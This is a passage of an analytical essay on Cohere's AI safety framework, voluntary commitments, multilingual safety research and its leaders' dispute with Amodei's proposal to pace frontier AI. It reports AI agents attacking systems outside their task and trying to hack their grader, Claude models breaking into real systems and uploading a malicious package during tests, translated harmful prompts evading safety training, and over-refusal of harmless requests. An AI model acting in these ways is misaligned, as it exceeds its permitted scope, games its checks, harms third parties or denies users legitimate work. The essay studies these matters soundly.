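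The measured rate of harmful replies depends heavily on who judges them. In a smaller sample, GPT-4 rated 30.8% of the original model's replies as harmful, while human raters rated 56.7% as harmful. After both stages of training, those rates fell to 14.4% and 30.5%. Aakanksha and colleagues call this a high level of agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters, which seems generous. The training clearly helped by either measure, but people still found nearly a third of the replies harmful.

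### Why English safety training may not carry over

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined the internal representations of several models as they read harmful prompts in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. In most combinations of model and language, less than 10% of the signal associated with refusal in English remained. Literal translations and locally adapted prompts produced similar representations, which suggests that the models understood the subject but did not connect it to the refusals they had learned in English.

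The effect varies a lot between models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models on 200 harmful requests in English and then in dozens of other languages. Olmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, complied with none of the requests in English but with 13.7% after translation. The rate for Meta's Llama 3.3 fell from 13.0% to 5.3%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 stayed below 1% throughout. English safety training can carry over to other languages, but a developer cannot tell from English tests whether it has. None of the eight models in the main comparison is Cohere's.

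Models can also refuse too much. OpenAI's GPT-OSS complied with almost no harmful requests, but it also refused 31.8% of requests labelled harmless. Human reviewers disputed some of those labels, so the true figure may be lower. Over-refusal also matters to Cohere's customers. In its safety framework, Cohere (2025) gives the example of a model that refuses to summarise non-English résumés more often than English ones, which could keep applicants from getting jobs.

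### What Cohere has promised

Cohere has joined at least four voluntary agreements that bear on safety.

| Agreement | Date | What companies promise |
|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary AI commitments | September 2023 | Test models before release, with help from outsiders; protect unreleased weights; publish capabilities and limitations; help users recognise AI-generated audio and images |
| Canada's voluntary code for advanced generative AI | September 2023 | Assess and reduce risks; test for bias and weaknesses; publish information about systems; monitor them for harm after release |
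| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks; hold back a model if the company cannot keep its risks below them |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2025 | Document models and follow a copyright policy; for the most powerful models, also assess and limit large-scale risks |

The EU code is the only one tied directly to a binding law, the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. By a standard estimate, training takes six calculations per token of text for each parameter the model uses at a time. Command A+ uses 25 billion, so it would exceed that threshold at about 67 trillion tokens. That would be a very large training run for a model of its size, so the chapter may well not apply to it.

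The Seoul agreement is more demanding because companies must decide in advance which risks they would refuse to accept. They had until the Paris AI summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks. Cohere published its framework on 11 February, the summit's last day, and linked it to its industry commitments.

### What the safety framework covers

The framework covers deliberate misuse, such as writing malware, and harm from ordinary use, such as a false answer that hurts someone. Cohere ranks these harms by how likely and how severe they would be in a business. It considers discrimination in summaries of job applications both likely and severe. Malware and child sexual abuse material would be worse, but Cohere calls them unlikely because employers control what their staff do with company software.

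Security is covered in particular detail, including limits on who can access unreleased models and tests in which outsiders try to break into the software that customers install. Cohere has since appointed its first chief information security officer, Jaya Baloo, and signed a letter of intent to buy AISLE, a security company.

Cohere's framework deliberately leaves out thresholds for catastrophic risks, such as models helping with nuclear weapons or copying themselves. Cohere argues that research on these dangers is immature. Studies of biological weapons, for instance, often test whether a model provides information but don't compare it with an internet search or consider the other steps an attacker would need. This is a fair criticism of some studies, but Cohere had promised thresholds in Seoul, and weak evidence about a risk is a reason to test for it more carefully. The omission probably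 matters less while Cohere's models are so far behind the strongest ones, some of which are free to download. But the framework sets no level of ability at which Cohere would have to reconsider.

Cohere considers a model ready for launch when tests show "no significant regressions" from its earlier models. This standard stops safety from declining between versions, but it does not establish that the earlier version was safe enough. It could also miss a danger that comes with a new ability. If a model became much better at breaking into computer networks, for example, that would not obviously count as a regression. The team that builds the models also runs the final evaluation, and the chief scientist makes the launch decision on the chief executive's behalf.

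Cohere watches for abuse and can cut off offenders where it has "direct visibility", but the framework makes customers who run the models themselves responsible for their own monitoring. The free release of Command A+ weakens oversight further. Cohere rated malware as unlikely because of employers' controls, but those controls don't apply to someone who downloads the model at home.

### Outside checks

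Cohere says it publishes new models' results on standard tests such as BOLD, which looks for social bias in generated text. BOLD's prompts are in English, so it cannot reveal the kind of gap between languages that Cohere's own lab has studied. Cohere says it also tests for harmful outputs in its customers' languages. Artificial Analysis independently tested Command A+ at launch, with favourable results on false answers, one of the risks in the framework.

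The framework itself has received less outside judgement. Researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute commented on it before publication. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes it among twelve such policies from AI developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The paper compares the policies but does not grade them, so inclusion is not an endorsement.

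The Canadian AI Safety Institute could provide a stronger check, and Cohere must keep working with it as a condition of the federal investment. In the framework, Cohere says it cooperates with such institutes by submitting its "public models" for benchmarks and red teaming. Testing a model that is already public can reveal problems for Cohere to fix in the next version, but if the model's weights are open, Cohere can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

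## What do Cohere's leaders say about AI risk, and do their arguments hold?

Gomez, Pineau and Frosst all regard talk of human extinction as a distraction from more immediate dangers. Gomez now also accuses the leading AI laboratories of using such fears to write rules that suit themselves. That accusation is more convincing than the leaders' other arguments. Events in 2026 have weakened the arguments that very capable AI is far off and that people could not realistically lose control of it, although those events have not shown that AI will cause extinction.

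### What Gomez has said since 2023

In June 2023 Gomez told the Financial Times that debating whether AI could wipe out humanity was an "absurd use of our time". By November, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, he had softened a little, saying that long-term risks were worth studying but were a poor guide for public policy. In June 2024 he doubted that AI would soon exceed people at every kind of task.

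Gomez was not against safety commitments. In a statement to the US Senate, he presented Cohere as the only language-model developer to have signed both the White House's updated voluntary commitments and Canada's code. Several leading laboratories had agreed to the first version of the White House commitments before Cohere joined.

In June 2026, just after a lunch with G7 leaders, Gomez dismissed calls for a pause in AI development. He said democracies should deploy AI faster and coordinate on its downsides, such as threats to child safety and cyberattacks, according to French Tech Journal's *AI pioneer Aidan Gomez warns democracies are losing the AI race*.

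He returned to the subject of extinction on 16 September at ALL IN, a large AI conference in Montreal. He said that people who give a 10% chance of extinction are misleading the public, because the number is only a "gut vibe check". He preferred to concentrate on "less sci-fi risks". Be Giant's *How leaders of Canadian-made AI are working to dampen fears* quotes him naming cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, which he called "real, tangible, measurable things".

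Gomez is right that nobody can calculate the chance of extinction the way an insurer calculates the chance of a car crash, since there are no past cases to count. That is a reason to be very uncertain, but it doesn't make the chance small, and his confidence that the danger is remote is a gut judgement too. His remark about biological weapons is also somewhat at odds with Cohere's 2025 safety framework, in which the company called research on such dangers immature and set no thresholds for them.

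### How Pineau and Frosst differ from him

Pineau's argument is the most commercial. In a May 2026 interview with AFP, *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult*, she says Cohere rallies around the slogan "ROI over AGI" and spends little time on AGI. She complains that some people have "made people scared of AI" instead of explaining the real risks. She lists lost jobs, data privacy and infrastructure security, which she hears about from banks, hospitals and governments. She doesn't list biological weapons, which Gomez would name four months later.

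Frosst is more dismissive of AI's supposed powers. It is "super useful", he said in February 2026, but not "a god inside a computer" (BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric*). That June he spoke to trainees at an AI safety school that Cohere sponsored. Romanska (2026) reports in *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future* that he finds it unrealistic that machines would escape their servers or become self-aware. He worries more about energy use, misinformation and a wider gap between rich and poor.

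Frosst also defined safety, more plainly than either of his colleagues has. He said a safe model follows its "preamble", the standing instructions that a customer writes before anyone uses the model. In his view, developers should not build their own norms into training. A private company might forbid hacking, for instance, while a national security agency might want a model that can hack so that it can test its own defences.

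This suits Cohere's business, because its customers run the models and have very different needs. It works less well against the dangers Gomez named at ALL IN. A model that follows any preamble will also follow one written by somebody who wants a biological weapon, and anyone can write a preamble for Cohere's open-weight models.

### The plan Gomez was answering

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a proposal to slow AI development, in the same week of September as Gomez's essay on AI rules. Amodei gives two reasons. One is that AI has begun to speed up its own development by helping to build its successors. The other is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage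 was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group that behaved no better could take over much of the internet.

He proposes three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** outside experts, such as METR's, get the same kind of access as employees and check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- **Coordination among democracies:** frontier companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would be "legally challenging", Amodei writes, and would need government support.
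- **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with attention to how anyone could verify them.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that they have done so. Training would continue. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

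Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly are restricting competition, and courts can punish them for it under competition law, whatever their motive. So the laboratories would need either a change in the law or a government order to slow down.

### The cartel essay

On 13 September 2026 Cohere published Gomez's reply, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He writes that he does not downplay the risks and that AI needs guardrails. He also warns that cyberattacks are becoming cheaper faster than defences are improving. He objects to a few dominant Silicon Valley companies setting the safety standards and the speed of progress for everyone else while exempt from competition rules. He calls this a cartel and uses two historical examples to explain why.

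In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold. It gave official status to three rating agencies but never published criteria for a fourth to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. The agencies earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated, so they had a reason to be generous. They later gave top ratings to securities built on risky mortgages, which helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

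Gomez's other example is from Europe, where carmakers won an exemption from competition law in 1985. They argued that cars were complicated and dangerous if badly maintained, so manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them. The safety argument was reasonable, but the exemption also gave carmakers power over independent garages.

The rating agencies were too soft on the companies that paid them, while the carmakers could be too hard on outsiders. Embedded evaluators could also be too soft if laboratories choose and pay them, or if governments approve only a few. The sensible remedy is to publish the criteria, let new evaluators in and find another way to pay for the work. None of this requires anyone to give up on evaluation, or even on a slowdown.

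Gomez instead proposes what the essay's subtitle calls "evidenced standards", written with wider participation. This would work reasonably well for hacking, where testers can measure what a model can do. It is harder to apply to loss of control, because by the time the evidence is conclusive, it may be too late to write the standard.

Cohere's public case rests on four separate claims about AI, and they do not stand or fall together.

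### Is superhuman AI still distant?

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Professional forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast was bolder than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

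Programming has changed just as quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that models could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at major AI companies.

Gomez could fairly reply that he doubted AI would exceed people *uniformly*, and that a model can be excellent at mathematics and still poor at other work. But an AI system does not have to be better than people at everything to be dangerous. One that was better at breaking into computers than any defender was at protecting them would be a serious problem, even if it were poor at other work.

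Todd's review is good evidence against relaxed timelines, but it covers only 18 months and measures things like test scores and revenue. It doesn't show that more capable models will turn against people. It also supports Gomez a little, since the company leaders he distrusts slightly overestimated progress.

### Is loss of control unrealistic?

Frosst's example of an unrealistic scenario was a machine escaping its server. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents that came close to this, in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

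In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic partly blamed the mistaken set-up, but it also judged that the models had misbehaved by discounting signs that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

The incidents also expose a gap in Frosst's definition of safety. The models were trying to follow their instructions, which contained a false statement about where the models were. A model that follows instructions faithfully can still cause harm when the person who wrote them has made a mistake. In the OpenAI incident, the agents went further and attacked targets outside their task, so they would be unsafe by his definition too.

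The incidents were still a long way from causing extinction. Claude did not try to resist a shutdown or seize power, and people found and investigated the intrusions. To kill everyone, an AI system would also need to evade or defeat human efforts to stop it, keep itself running and gain access to something lethal on a global scale. The incidents provide no evidence that current models can do this. But they show that models can leave the boundaries their developers intended and damage real systems, so "unrealistic" is too strong a word for the risk of losing control. Self-awareness, which Frosst also mentioned, has little bearing on that risk.

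### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Gomez's main complaint in 2023 was that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms. This is plausible because politicians have limited time, but the best direct evidence is against it, at least for ordinary people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers worry more about catastrophe, but not less about harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments could not show how legislators divide their time, which is closer to what Gomez meant.

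The division between present and future harms has also become less clear. Amodei and Gomez both list cyberattacks and biological weapons as risks. Amodei also lists economic disruption, which overlaps with Pineau's concern about jobs. An outside evaluator who tests whether a model will break into a hospital's network is working on both a present harm and loss of control.

In the United States, the larger obstacle to rules of either kind appears to be opposition to regulation. After months of alarming incidents, the country is further from governing AI than it was a few years ago, according to *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (Burke, 2026). If talk of extinction were taking up all the political energy, it would probably have produced at least some strict laws to prevent it.

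### Would safety rules entrench the leading firms?

The few companies that understand the most powerful models could shape AI rules in their own favour, even if Cohere were wrong about everything else. If superhuman AI were two years away, people might lose control of it, and discussing this took no attention from other harms, governments would need strict rules quickly. They would have to ask those companies for advice, which would give the companies an excellent opportunity to influence the rules, so a greater danger could make the problem Gomez describes worse.

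Regulation could favor large developers through fixed costs. If audits and evaluators cost every developer US$20 million a year, that would be about 5% of Cohere's annual revenue, assuming its current rate is around US$400 million, but only 0.05% for a company earning US$40 billion. Lawmakers can avoid this by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models. Amodei addresses his plan to frontier companies, and Command A+ is so far behind the frontier that limiting the leaders' speed would probably help Cohere catch up, whereas a cartel usually protects its members from competitors.

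Rules about open weights would affect Cohere more directly. A developer that had released a model's weights could not comply with a law requiring it to monitor every user or withdraw a dangerous model. In July 2026 Cohere signed an open letter from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supporting open weights. Frosst's reason, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (2026), was that without user control AI becomes "just another piece of tech oligarchy control". OpenAI and Google also signed but Anthropic did not, so the biggest laboratories evidently don't act as a bloc on this issue.

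The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues against the idea that safety warnings are a business strategy in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He points out that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology, and that by 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he already hoped AI developers could be persuaded to cooperate instead of racing. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Gomez's objection that such numbers are guesses applies here too, but most of the respondents were academics rather than people with an AI lab to protect.

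This convincingly defends Amodei's sincerity but does much less to answer the worry about entrenchment, because sincere people can write rules that favour their own companies. Dave Karpf, who regularly analyses technology executives' manifestos and has no stake in Cohere, makes roughly this argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further, calling the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse".

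The US government's next step partly supports these fears. On 29 September President Trump hosted AI executives for the signing of a voluntary 308-word safety pact. Burke reports that it asks advanced laboratories to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. This is the sort of self-regulation Gomez opposes, but its obvious fault is weakness. Because the pact carries no penalties, it can do little to keep a smaller competitor out.

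Amodei has since moved towards binding law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and to pace the frontier more generally. Like Gomez, Amodei rejects a complete pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". Legislation answers part of the cartel charge, since elected politicians would pass the rules and courts could review them, but Anthropic's draft could still become the starting point.

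### Hinton and the commercial interests

Hinton was among Cohere's first investors, but he disagrees with its leaders about the danger AI poses to humanity. He left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Alexander quotes him as putting the chance that it destroys humanity at 10% to 50%. According to Forbes Australia, he said at a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence was closer than he had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Gomez would be right to call the percentage a guess, but Hinton's argument does not depend on it. If people build something more intelligent than themselves before they know how to control it, they are taking a serious risk, whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 50%.

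Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks who warns of catastrophe, appeared at the same ALL IN conference as Gomez. His research organisation, LawZero, is developing an AI system meant to be safer and more truthful than current models. He told the audience that the system could give countries such as Canada and Germany more influence. Bengio worries about losing control of AI and also supports sovereign AI, so Cohere's customers can want sovereign AI without dismissing that worry.

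Both sides of the September dispute had money at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. A slowdown could also preserve Anthropic's lead. But Amodei did make a modest sacrifice in November, when he postponed training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks.

Cohere published its essay the same week it signed the Aleph Alpha merger agreement, while it was seeking new investment. It sells itself as the alternative to American laboratories, so distrust of them is good for its business. In June, after the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Pineau said more potential customers were getting in touch (BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*). Cohere also has less to lose than Anthropic from playing down extreme risks, because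 few people would expect its current models to cause them.

These interests are good reasons to check each company's claims against outside evidence. Karpf and Wheeler, who don't sell AI, reach conclusions similar to Gomez's about entrenchment. The academics in Alexander's survey share many of Amodei's worries about loss of control. So does Hinton, even though his investment in Cohere gave him a financial reason to hope that Gomez was right.
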